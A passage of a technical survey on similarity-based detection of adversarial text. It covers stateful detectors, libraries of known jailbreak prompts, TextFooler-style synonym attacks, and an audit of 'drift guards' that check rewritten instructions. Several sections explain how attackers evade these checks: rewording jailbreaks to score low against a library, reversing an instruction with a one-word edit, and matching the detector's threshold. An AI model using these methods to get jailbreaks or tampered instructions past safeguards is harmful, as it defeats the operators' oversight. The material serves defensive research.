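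This method would be harder to apply to text. Its second test needs at least 15 similar queries, and the method took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. A text attack that takes 33 queries could finish before the method detects it. An honest sender can also produce a trend, for example by rewording a message each time a spam filter blocks it.

Lee and colleagues also point out a weakness in how stateful detectors compute similarity. The measure that a defender would ideally use, D, is often too slow to compare every query with a large store, so the system uses a cheaper approximation, D̃. An attacker can then look for pairs of queries x and x′ such that

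D(x, x′) ≤ ε but D̃(x, x′) ≥ δ

where ε is a small distance and δ a large one. These queries are near-copies, but the detector treats them as unrelated. A modified version of an existing attack evaded Blacklight in this way. The proposed remedy is to make part of the approximation random and keep the random values secret, so that the attacker can't predict how the detector will compare two queries.

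A text detector that uses MinHash has a similar problem. Broder and colleagues warned that someone who knows which shingles are in the sample can avoid changing them. In stateful detection, the attacker would do the reverse and change the sampled shingles so that near-copies look different. Keeping MinHash's random values secret would help here too, but not where even the exact score is a poor measure, as Jaccard is for paraphrases.

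All these results are for images, though a later version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) also illustrates how the method extends to text classification. A small software package, *Adversarial examples detection on text (BlackBox Attacks)*, searches submitted sentences for near-copies by fuzzy string matching, but its documentation gives no test results. The detection rates for images aren't reliable estimates for text, where attacks can be shorter and harmless users often reuse wording.

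### A library of known attacks

Many attackers copy prompts that others have published. A defender can collect these prompts, compare each input with them, and flag the input if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold. Unlike stateful detection, this method can catch an attack on its first query.

In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that stores embeddings of known attacks and computes the cosine similarity or distance between each one and the incoming prompt. They tried it and four other defences on six small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 74 attack prompts for each combination of model and defence. A separate language model judged whether each response complied with the attack, and people checked some of its judgements.

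About 25–30% of the attacks still succeeded against the larger of these models with the library in place. If the system blocked every prompt it flagged, the library must have missed at least that share of them, and possibly more, because the models would have refused some of the prompts that got through.

The result doesn't show how much the library helped. The tests without defences used different and generally simpler prompts, so the success rates aren't comparable. The paper also gives no false positive rate, and a library with a low enough threshold could stop every attack by flagging nearly everything.

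For comparison, a filter based on keywords and text patterns was also tried in the same test, and about 42% of attacks still succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B. The most effective defence was to have another model check the response before the user saw it. With this check, no attack succeeded against two of the models, and about 9.5% succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B. When the response is checked, it doesn't matter whether the attack's wording is new.

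The main weakness of a library is new wording. Jaiswal and colleagues expect embeddings to recognise paraphrases of known attacks but to struggle with attacks that lie elsewhere in the embedding space, including those deliberately written to score low against the library. In their tests, long prompts that build up to a harmful request through a story or chain of reasoning repeatedly got past the filters. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes that detectors built on known examples become less accurate because new jailbreaks often differ substantially from earlier ones. It proposes updating the detector continuously.

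Adding the right examples can make a large difference, as it did when Tehabsim and colleagues gave MTK examples of SAA attacks. But the defender must first obtain an example of the new attack, and its earliest users may evade detection before anyone has recorded one.

Published collections can also be out of date. When Jaiswal and colleagues tested jailbreaks without any defence, success rates ranged from 50% for prompts from one specialist source to 0% for those from a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks. They describe some popular prompts as outdated or patched. A library of such prompts could detect most old attacks while mostly blocking prompts that would have failed anyway. The defender should test it on attacks that appeared after it was compiled and that still work against the victim model.

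A high score can also reflect a shared topic. A student who asks why a well-known jailbreak works, or a security researcher who quotes one in a report, may use many of the same words as the attack. Sentence encoders place texts on the same topic close together, so a cosine threshold that catches loose paraphrases of an attack is likely to also flag discussions of it.

Jaccard similarity can miss a known attack prompt inside a long input. Suppose an attacker pastes a known prompt with 300 distinct words into a document, giving the whole input 3,000 distinct words. The Jaccard similarity between the two is only 300/3,000, or 0.10, even though the input contains every word of the attack. The containment of the stored prompt in the input, which is the fraction of the prompt's distinct words that also appear in the input, is 1. Long documents contain so much ordinary vocabulary that containment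 of single words would produce many false matches, but containment of three-word shingles (sequences of three consecutive words) would reveal the copied passage.

With embeddings, the defender can split the document into passages and compare each one with the library of stored prompts, so that the harmless text doesn't dilute the attack. Comparing 50 passages with 10,000 prompts takes 500,000 comparisons, and more comparisons make an accidental match more likely. The defender therefore has to set the threshold using harmless documents split and compared in the same way.

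## Why do many adversarial texts pass a similarity threshold?

Many attack programs check the similarity score before they submit a text. The attacker usually wants the edited text to keep its meaning, so the program computes the cosine between each candidate and the original and rejects any candidate below a set minimum, ε. It accepts an edited text x′ only if

s(x, x′) ≥ ε

A detector flags a text x′ only if its similarity to the original, s(x, x′), is below a threshold t. If an attack outputs only texts whose similarity is at least ε, a detector that uses the same encoder and original as the attack will flag none of them when t is no higher than ε.

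Suppose a program with a minimum of 0.90 tries four edits of a message:

| Edit | Cosine to the original | Does it mislead the victim? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | No | Keeps searching |
| B | 0.93 | Yes | Submits it |
| C | 0.86 | Yes | Rejects it |
| D | 0.78 | Yes | Rejects it |

A detector with a threshold of 0.90 would flag C and D, but it never receives them. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, the likelihood ratio of a flag for this attack is 0/0.05 = 0, so a flagged text did not come from this attack. A threshold of 0.95 would catch B but also flag every harmless text that scores between 0.90 and 0.95, and the attacker could respond by raising the minimum similarity.

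Attack designers still use similarity limits. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) includes a similarity threshold among its stopping rules, because without one the attack can change a text so much that its meaning drifts. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) combines a minimum similarity with a yes-or-no check that the text's core assertion is unchanged.

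### When the attack and the detector compute different scores

A detector can catch some adversarial texts if its similarity score differs from the one the attack checks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, describe such a difference in TextFooler, a widely studied attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.878 under the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), but after each replacement it compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original.

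Small changes can therefore add up. A cosine of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so two edits that each turn the embedding that far in the same direction leave it about 57 degrees from the original, at a cosine of only 0.54. Removing the similarity check raised TextFooler's success rate only from 85% to 89% on news articles and from 90% to 91% on Yelp reviews, so the check rejected few edits that would have worked. A detector that compares the final text with the original could flag some of these texts even at a threshold of 0.878.

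Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that TextFooler embeds only a window of 15 words around each replacement. A detector that embeds the whole text will usually register a smaller change, which makes the attack harder to catch. If the encoder averaged word vectors, a drop of 0.05 in cosine similarity for a 15-word window would shrink to about 0.0005 for a text of 150 words.

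(Morris gives TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, not 0.878. An angle of 0.5 radians has a cosine of 0.878, so the two figures may express the same limit in different units. A defender who copied the lower figure as a cosine threshold would pass far more attacks.)

The detector may also use a different encoder from the attacker's, or Jaccard similarity, which most of these attacks don't restrict. In either case, a text that meets the attacker's minimum similarity may still fall below the detector's threshold.

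### Do the limits preserve meaning?

In 2020, Morris and colleagues tested whether the limits then in use worked as intended. They studied two attacks that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. GeneticAttack searches for the best combination of swaps by repeatedly mixing and altering candidates. For each attack on each dataset, they asked ten people about each of 100 successful edits.

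The participants saw the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

How people rate similarity depends on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words. For example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The two phrases have much the same structure, but only the first is praise.

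A grammar checker also found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In a separate test on single-sentence film reviews, people labelled 57% of TextFooler's edited reviews and 18.6% of the real ones as computer-altered, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.

To find stricter limits, Morris and colleagues then asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they chose a minimum cosine of 0.90 between the embeddings of the old and new word, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. With that limit, they generated edits at five minimum cosines for the whole text, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate 100 edits at each. At 0.98, the average rating reached "agree".

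The limit of 0.98 applies to a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, not to USE.

Adding a grammar check to the two limits produced a stricter attack called TFAdjusted. Its edits received average meaning ratings of 4.06 on long film reviews, 3.94 on Yelp reviews and 4.18 on single-sentence film reviews. People's accuracy at telling real from altered reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing gives 50%. But the attack's success rate also fell, from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The last column of the table gives the results after Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on word pairs, leaving the grammar check and the 0.98 limit in place.

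| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | TFAdjusted without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI, sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

(In SNLI and MNLI, the victim decides whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another.)

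The word limit restricted the attack more than the 0.98 cosine limit did. Without the word limit, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts while keeping every edited text at a cosine of at least 0.98 to its original. Removing the 0.98 limit while keeping the word limit raised success only to between 23% and 45%. A detector with the same encoder and a threshold of 0.98 would have flagged none of the texts edited without the word limit. It compares whole texts, so it has no equivalent of that limit.

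If an attacker sets a low minimum similarity, the attack can produce texts whose meaning has changed, so a score above that minimum doesn't assure a defender that the meaning is the same. A high minimum leaves fewer successful attacks, but those that remain are hard to detect from the score. With a minimum of 0.98, they all score between 0.98 and 1, so a detector could catch them only by flagging texts that differ very little from the original by this measure.

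These surviving edits show up more clearly in Jaccard similarity. On single-sentence reviews, TFAdjusted changed 11.1% of the words on average. If all the words are distinct and every replacement is new to the text, the score is 0.889/1.111, or 0.80. TextFooler changed 18.9%, which gives 0.68 under the same assumptions. Harmless edits that replaced as many words would get the same scores.

TFAdjusted's low success rate doesn't seem to result from too little searching. Under the same strict limits, GeneticAttack's search method sent about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's, but succeeded on only 12.0% of the single-sentence reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's. But both searches only swap words for near-synonyms, and Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would fare against paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning.

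### Are most synonym attacks invalid?

Hauser and colleagues go further and argue that nearly all successful synonym attacks fail to preserve meaning. They ran four attacks on BERT, using news articles and Yelp reviews, and collected 100 word replacements from each attack. Five people saw each replacement in a short stretch of its original context and rated from 1 to 7 whether it preserved the meaning. The table shows the share of replacements with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

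| Attack | Where replacement words come from | Minimum cosine (USE) | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest words in an embedding space that separates antonyms | 0.878 | 24% |
| PWWS | Synonyms in the dictionary database WordNet | None | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts for the position | 0.2 | 7% |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for the position | 0.936 | 3% |

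BAE has the highest minimum cosine similarity but the worst replacements. It chooses words that fit the context, and opposites often fit too. A high cosine similarity between sentences did not filter out the bad replacements.

Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement preserves meaning, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ

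where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes two words has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Weighted by the number of words each attack actually changed, the estimates were about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. Between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks were therefore invalid by this standard.

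The formula assumes that the quality of one replacement is independent of the others in the same text. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimates too generous to the attacks, partly because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. It could also make the estimates too harsh. If every attack changed the same number of words, and each text's replacements were either all good or all bad, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Requiring every replacement to pass is also strict, since one odd synonym can leave a review's verdict unchanged. There is strong evidence that most of these attacks damage the text, but the 96–99% range is less certain than it looks.

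They also object to the 0.98 threshold of Morris and colleagues. People judged some replacements with lower scores to be valid, so a threshold chosen for its average rating excludes acceptable edits. In their own data, people were more likely to accept a replacement when the cosine was higher, both for word pairs and for whole texts. The score therefore carries some information about meaning, but no single threshold separates valid from invalid edits.

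Whether an invalid attack matters depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer gains little from a message that readers can't understand, but someone who tampers with a safety instruction may want the very change of meaning that the limit was supposed to prevent. In either case, invalid attacks are a problem for testing detectors, because a detector can reach a high detection rate by catching garbled texts that few real attackers would send.

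### Better constraints make harder targets

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) estimate in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* that up to 70% of generated adversarial examples should be discarded because they don't preserve the original meaning. They attribute this to encoders that place texts with opposite meanings close together. A stricter cosine threshold therefore also rejects many edits that preserve meaning.

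Their alternative encoder averages embeddings from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, including sentiment and emotion. To separate good reviews from bad ones, a classifier has to place "so good" and "so bad" far apart. They counted an attack as a real success only if it misled the victim model and people judged that it kept the original meaning. With the new encoder as the constraint, the real success rate was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high as with existing encoders. The encoder's sensitivity to a change depends on the labels, though, and a change of date or dosage might not affect any of them.

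A cosine limit also misses edits that readers find odd. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) examined 1,800 customer reviews that TextFooler had altered to mislead a classifier that predicts the writer's gender. One review mentioned importing equipment from the US and China, and the attack changed "china" to "porcelain". Another edit replaced "bill" with "lois", which is French for "laws".

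People rated how different each edited review was from the original, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different), and the average was 2.82. Altered names of people, places or organisations were the only kind of oddity with a statistically significant effect, and reviews containing them averaged 3.12. Together, altered names, mismatched word forms and foreign words explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

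Tonni and colleagues then added rules against all three and ran the attack again on the 449 reviews with ratings of 4 or 5. Ratings improved for 247 of them, and the overall average fell to 2.54. This average overstates the improvement because they kept the old version whenever the new one was no better. Most reviews had only one rating, and when three people rated the same review, all three agreed only 7% of the time. So some reviews with unusually bad ratings would probably have scored better the second time even without the new rules.

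*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) no longer uses cosine similarity to decide whether an edit preserves meaning. Some of its attacks still use cosine to filter candidates during the search, because running a stricter check on thousands of them would take too much computation. An edit counts in the final results only if a language model judges that the original and edited questions imply each other. Edits that passed this check still made language models less faithful to the documents supplied with the question, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini.

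No encoder can fully solve this problem. If a similarity score measured meaning perfectly, every attack that preserved the meaning would score 1, the same as an unedited text. A better encoder can help a defender notice that "not" has been removed from an instruction, but it makes attacks harder to detect when they keep the meaning and exploit the victim model's sensitivity to wording.

### How a cosine near 1 can accompany a different output

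A small change in a text's embedding may be enough to change a classifier's decision. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* gives the example of a spam message, "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it", reworded as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." A small classifier that works on BERT embeddings labels the original as spam but not the reworded version, although the cosine similarity between them is 0.992. The two messages share 6 of 14 distinct words, so their Jaccard score is only 0.43.

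A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees. The classifier is a logistic regression, which computes w · x from a message's embedding x and learned weights w, and labels the message as spam if the result is positive. The boundary between spam and legitimate mail is therefore the set of embeddings at right angles to w. If an embedding lies at an angle φ from that boundary, rotating it toward the boundary by slightly more than φ changes the label, and its cosine similarity with the original can still be as high as about cos φ.

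Cosine similarity measures how far an embedding turns in any direction, regardless of whether it crosses the boundary that determines the classifier's label. A message whose embedding is 5 degrees from that boundary could change sides with a cosine of nearly 0.996. A detector with a threshold of 0.90 allows a turn of about 26 degrees, so it can rule out a changed label only for messages more than 26 degrees from the boundary. The attacker still has to find a real sentence with a suitable embedding, which may not exist.

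The example also shows how a similarity limit can make an attack harder to detect. The paper's other altered e-mail, with a cosine of 0.735, is a string of random letters. It also got past the classifier and scored better on the simulated attacker's objective, so an attacker with no limit would have preferred it. A minimum cosine of 0.90 leaves only the readable message, which a detector with the same threshold lets through.

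Adversarial texts can score high even when nobody enforces a minimum similarity. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite deceptive personal stories to fool a classifier that tries to separate true stories from false ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, about chance. The rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with their originals. All of them scored above 0.80, and 90.8% scored at least 0.90, so a detector with a threshold of 0.90 would have flagged fewer than one in ten. The fall in accuracy is less impressive because the classifier was weak to begin with, but this doesn't affect the similarity scores.

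Attacks written by language models can also mislead much stronger models while passing a similarity check, as *From Insight to Exploit* found.

### Attacks that fool the similarity model

Many of these texts pass because they do resemble their originals, so the similarity score is roughly right about them. Others can pass because the sentence encoder is wrong, and an attacker can look for its errors. Morris calls a text that fools the similarity model a second-order adversarial example. A first-order example misleads the victim model, but the similarity model is correct to accept it.

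In one of his examples, the victim must decide whether a statement follows from the sentence "Two bearded men sit side by side." The original statement is "Two men are sitting down", and the edited one is "Two women are standing down". The victim correctly changes its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". But USE gives the two statements a cosine of 0.93, so a standard attack program would record a success against the victim. The error belongs to USE. (Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43, because the statements are so short.)

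Morris measured how often this happens with USE and BERTScore. For first-order examples, he replaced words with synonyms from WordNet and looked for edits that misled one of nine classifiers. For second-order examples, he replaced at least three words with antonyms and checked only whether the similarity score stayed above the threshold. In both cases, he used a language model to screen out replacements that were improbable in context.

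In one test, the similarity limit was varied and the success rate of synonym attacks was plotted against that of antonym attacks. A useful similarity model accepts many synonym edits before accepting antonym edits, which gives a large area under the curve. Dividing this area by the product of the two maximum success rates puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if the area is 0.105 and the maximum rates are 70% and 30%, the result is 0.105/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5.

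USE scored higher than BERTScore for all nine classifiers. The gap was clear for sentence pairs from SNLI, where USE scored 0.68 to 0.73 and BERTScore scored 0.57 to 0.59. For one of the film-review classifiers, USE scored 0.383 and BERTScore scored 0.382, which is effectively a tie with 100 texts per attack. Neither model did especially well on the film reviews.

In a different test, BERTScore did better than USE at distinguishing sentence pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings when the sentences shared most of their words. Its AUROC was 0.662, compared with 0.608 for USE. On a set of synonym and antonym replacements, BERTScore reached 0.710 and USE 0.635. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and USE at judging larger ones. If so, a defender's choice between them would depend on how many words the expected attacks change.

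Second-order examples were rarer than first-order ones. At any given setting, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris concludes that most adversarial examples in the literature may be real errors by the attacked model.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the antonym attack needed three words with suitable antonyms, which many texts don't contain, while the synonym attack had no minimum number of changes. Morris also assumed that synonym edits keep the meaning, without asking people to check. When Hauser and colleagues asked people, they found that only 13% of PWWS's replacements, which also come from WordNet, clearly preserved the meaning. Some of Morris's first-order examples were therefore probably second-order ones.

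He cites human studies that, by his account, found attacks preserved meaning around 65% of the time. That figure is close to TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 out of 5. The rating is 66% of the maximum, but it doesn't mean that 66% of the edits preserved meaning. The evidence shows that fewer deliberate reversals of meaning pass an encoder's similarity threshold than might be feared. It is still unclear how many ordinary attacks depend on an encoder's mistake.

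### What a threshold costs an adaptive attacker

Published attacks with a similarity constraint need little change to become adaptive attacks on a similarity detector. An attacker who knows the detector's encoder, reference text and threshold t only has to use the same encoder and reference text and set the attack's minimum similarity to t.

This minimum can still make the attack fail more often. When Hauser and colleagues changed TextFooler to compare every candidate with the original text, keeping the minimum at 0.878, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. An adaptive attacker could expect roughly these lower rates against a detector that used USE with the same threshold and had access to the original text. With a minimum of 0.90 and a stricter word limit that a detector could not impose, the rates were 12% and 25%.

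These figures are more encouraging for a defender than the results of Morris and colleagues, whose attack kept a cosine of 0.98 and still succeeded on 75% of Yelp reviews once they removed the word limit. The two studies used different encoders. Hauser and colleagues also kept a loose word limit and used only reviews of fewer than 80 words, in which each replacement should move the embedding further. Both studies tested programs that swap single words. An attacker who can rephrase whole sentences has more candidates to choose from, so a similarity threshold might reduce their success rate less.

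An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the detector uses can require a high score under several common ones, though this means rejecting more candidates. Keeping the encoder secret may therefore make an attack harder, much as secret random values do in stateful detection, but an edit that scores high with one encoder may also score high with another.

An adaptive attacker submits only texts that pass the detector, so the useful measure is the share of attack attempts that still succeed. A defender can estimate this share by running an attack constrained by the detector's own encoder and threshold. A detector that lowers it from 85% to 25% makes attacks harder, even though it flags none of the submitted texts.

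## Do harmless rewrites score lower than harmful edits?

A similarity threshold can separate harmful edits from harmless rewrites only if the harmful edits lower the score more. In ordinary writing the opposite is common, because changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a rewrite that preserves the meaning may keep hardly any of the original words.

One instruction from Frias is "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." Changing "Withhold" to "Administer" reverses the meaning but gives a Jaccard score of 0.83. The restatement "Anyone with a tight chest must not get the trial medicine" keeps the meaning but shares only "the" and "chest" with the original, so it scores 2/20, or 0.10. A detector that flags scores below 0.80 would therefore flag the restatement and pass the reversal.

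### An audit of cosine thresholds

In August 2026, Frias published an audit of software that computes the cosine similarity between two texts and acts on a fixed threshold. One example is a "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. Others mark answers as correct or delete documents that seem redundant. Frias found nine such components by reading source code, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. A drift guard makes the same decision as a detector with a stored reference text, even if its developers weren't trying to catch attackers.

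The audit has two tasks. One is to tell whether two hypotheses lead to the same decision or opposite ones, and the other is to tell whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint or violates it. Each task has ten original texts, and each original has variants of four kinds:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Close paraphrase | Full restatement |
| Reversed meaning | Minimal-edit reversal | Reversal in new words |

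This gives 80 pairs in total. Frias scored them with nine encoder configurations based on seven models, including the one the drift guard used.

The first comparison imitates natural writing by comparing minimal-edit reversals with full restatements. The reversals had an average Jaccard score of about 0.715 with the original, and the restatements about 0.062. In all 180 combinations of original and configuration, the restatement moved the embedding between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far as the reversal did.

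In this comparison, AUROC measures how often cosine scores a faithful rewrite above a reversal. It was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewrite, and at most 0.04 in the other five.

The second comparison holds the overlap in wording constant. Minimal-edit reversals now compete with close paraphrases, and reversals in new words with full restatements. The reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, one for each configuration, task and level of overlap. (The 36 comparisons reuse the same 80 pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 36 independent trials would be.)

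The AUROC now ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, depending on the configuration and task. Some encoders did well on pairs with similar wording. BGE reached 0.900 on the hypotheses and 0.790 on the instructions, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.820. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten pairs of each kind, and the confidence interval for BGE's 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. The drift guard's configuration scored 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks overall, which is about chance.

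Cosine can therefore fall when an edit reverses the meaning, at least with some encoders, but a large change in wording lowers it more. A simple model shows how both comparisons can be true of the same encoder. In this model, a change in wording lowers the cosine by 0.40 × (1 − J), where J is the Jaccard score, and reversing the meaning lowers it by another 0.05. The values 0.40 and 0.05 are invented, but the Jaccard scores are the averages from the audit.

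| Variant | Jaccard | Cosine in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase | 0.715 | 0.886 |
| Minimal-edit reversal | 0.715 | 0.836 |
| Full restatement | 0.062 | 0.625 |
| Reversal in new words | 0.062 | 0.575 |

At either level of overlap, the reversal scores 0.05 lower than the faithful version. But if people mostly make minimal edits when they reverse a text's meaning and restate it fully when they keep the meaning, a detector that flags scores below 0.80 will flag only harmless texts. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0, so it is evidence against a reversal, however common reversals are.

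A better threshold doesn't solve this. In the model, a threshold of 0.86 separates the two variants with similar wording and 0.60 separates the two with different wording, but no single value does both. The 0.26 gap between these thresholds is close to the median of 0.264 that Frias measured.

### What the result means for test sets

The same encoders can look worse than useless or fairly good, depending on which pairs a test contains. In a test built from natural examples, the pairs with reversed meanings also tend to have the most similar wording, so the test mixes the effects of meaning and wording. Frias suggests that such tests may be one source of the belief that embeddings can't represent negation.

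By contrast, a test that uses unedited texts as its harmless examples overstates how well the detector works. Each harmless text is identical to its reference and scores 1, so any attack that lowers the score at all is easy to detect. The AUROC can be close to 1 even if the detector would flag most harmless rewrites.

Matching the wording by hand is difficult. In Frias's first, handwritten collection, the average overlap was 0.721 for one group of supposedly matched pairs and 0.520 for the other. Frias then generated variants with matched overlap, without using the encoders to choose them. Even so, the 180-to-0 result was briefly a headline claim about how embeddings work, until a review of the study found that the two kinds of variant differed in wording.

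A matched test shows whether an encoder can distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase. It doesn't show how well a threshold will work in use, because attackers and honest editors don't change the same amount of text. Someone tampering with an instruction file has good reason to change as little as possible, while an honest editor may reorganise a whole paragraph. A defender therefore also needs to test the detector on a realistic mixture of both kinds of edit.

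Frias tested the drift guard, which was set to flag rewrites with a cosine similarity below 0.60, on 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning and 15 that preserved it. It flagged none of them. The lowest score among the 56 harmful rewrites was 0.832, and a threshold of 0.80 would also have passed all 71.

Raising the threshold further wouldn't have helped much. Frias looked for the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of harmful rewrites flagged and the share of faithful ones passed. No threshold achieved a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias used the test data to choose it, and a coin flip gives 0.5.

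On 40 of these rewrites, which came from a separate writing session, the AUROC was 0.267, so a randomly chosen harmful rewrite had a higher cosine than a randomly chosen faithful one about 73% of the time. The AUROC was lowest for edits that changed a quantity or unit (0.067) or weakened "must" to "should" (0.125). It was higher for negations (0.442), the usual example of what embeddings miss. The order of the types is uncertain because the 30 harmful rewrites were split among several types.

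An encoder that does well on matched pairs may not fix the problem. When Frias replaced the drift guard's encoder with mxbai, the AUROC was 0.433 on the separately written rewrites, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another had an AUROC of 0.831 on the project's own rewrites but 0.533 on the separately written ones.

Tools that act on high scores have a related problem. An answer grader in the software library LlamaIndex, which accepts answers with a cosine of at least 0.8, accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. A filter in another library, LangChain, deletes a document as redundant at a similarity of 0.95. In 20% to 90% of cases, it deleted a document that disagreed with the one it kept. None of the four test suites that Frias examined for such components included two texts with similar wording but opposite decisions.

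The audit covers short instructions and hypotheses from one project, labeled by one person. Nobody outside the project had replicated it when it appeared. Its exact rates may not hold for other texts. But the size of the reversal problem should depend on how much the wording changes, which a defender can measure.

### The natural mixture is not always inverted

Harmful or wrong texts don't always resemble the reference more than harmless ones do. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about pharmaceutical process development. The paper compares a judge's scores for 505 answers with the answers' embedding similarity. The answers come from four groups, each split at its median similarity.

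| | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | 196 | 232 |
| Judged wrong | 55 | 22 |

In this sample, low similarity was weak evidence of an error. Of the 251 low-scoring answers, 22% were wrong, compared with 9% of the 254 high-scoring ones. The low-scoring half contained 71% of the wrong answers, but also 46% of the correct ones. Flagging every answer in that half would have caught 55 errors and raised 196 false alarms.

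These results probably differ from Frias's because a system that answers a question wrongly may discuss the wrong subject, which lowers the similarity. It doesn't start from the correct answer and change one word. The relation between similarity and correctness therefore depends on how the errors arise, as well as on the encoder.

### PAWS and pairs with the same words

*PAWS* ("Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling"; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, only some of which have the same meaning. Its opening example is "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which have a Jaccard score of 1 but describe flights in opposite directions.

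The models of the time were trained to recognise paraphrases on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on QQP can therefore learn that questions with the same words mean the same thing. In Frias's natural comparison, by contrast, the reversals had the most similar wording.

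Zhang and colleagues produced their pairs in two ways, the first of which was to swap words within a sentence. A program labelled each word or phrase by type, such as an adjective or a place, then refilled the sentence with the same words in different positions. It kept the result if a language model scored it as nearly as natural as the original. This turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?"

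The second way was to translate sentences into German and back. This changes the word order and sometimes a few words, but usually keeps the meaning. They kept only translations whose word counts had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the original's, compared with exactly 1 for the swapped pairs.

Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The meaning changed in 88% of the swapped Wikipedia sentences but stayed the same in 95% of the back-translated ones. In the combined collection, shared wording is a weak indicator of whether two sentences have the same meaning.

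The next table gives the accuracy of three models on QQP and on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. The first two embed each sentence separately and classify a pair as a paraphrase if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings exceeds 0.5. One is a bag-of-words model that uses single words and adjacent word pairs, and the other is a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence in both directions. BERT processes both sentences together and doesn't use cosine similarity.

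| Model | QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP only | PAWS, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words with cosine | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM with cosine | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT at first did hardly better than a program that called every pair a paraphrase. After also training on nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs, it reached 85.0% accuracy on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP.

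The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from the same examples. The BiLSTM improved to 57.6%, but always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored about 69%.

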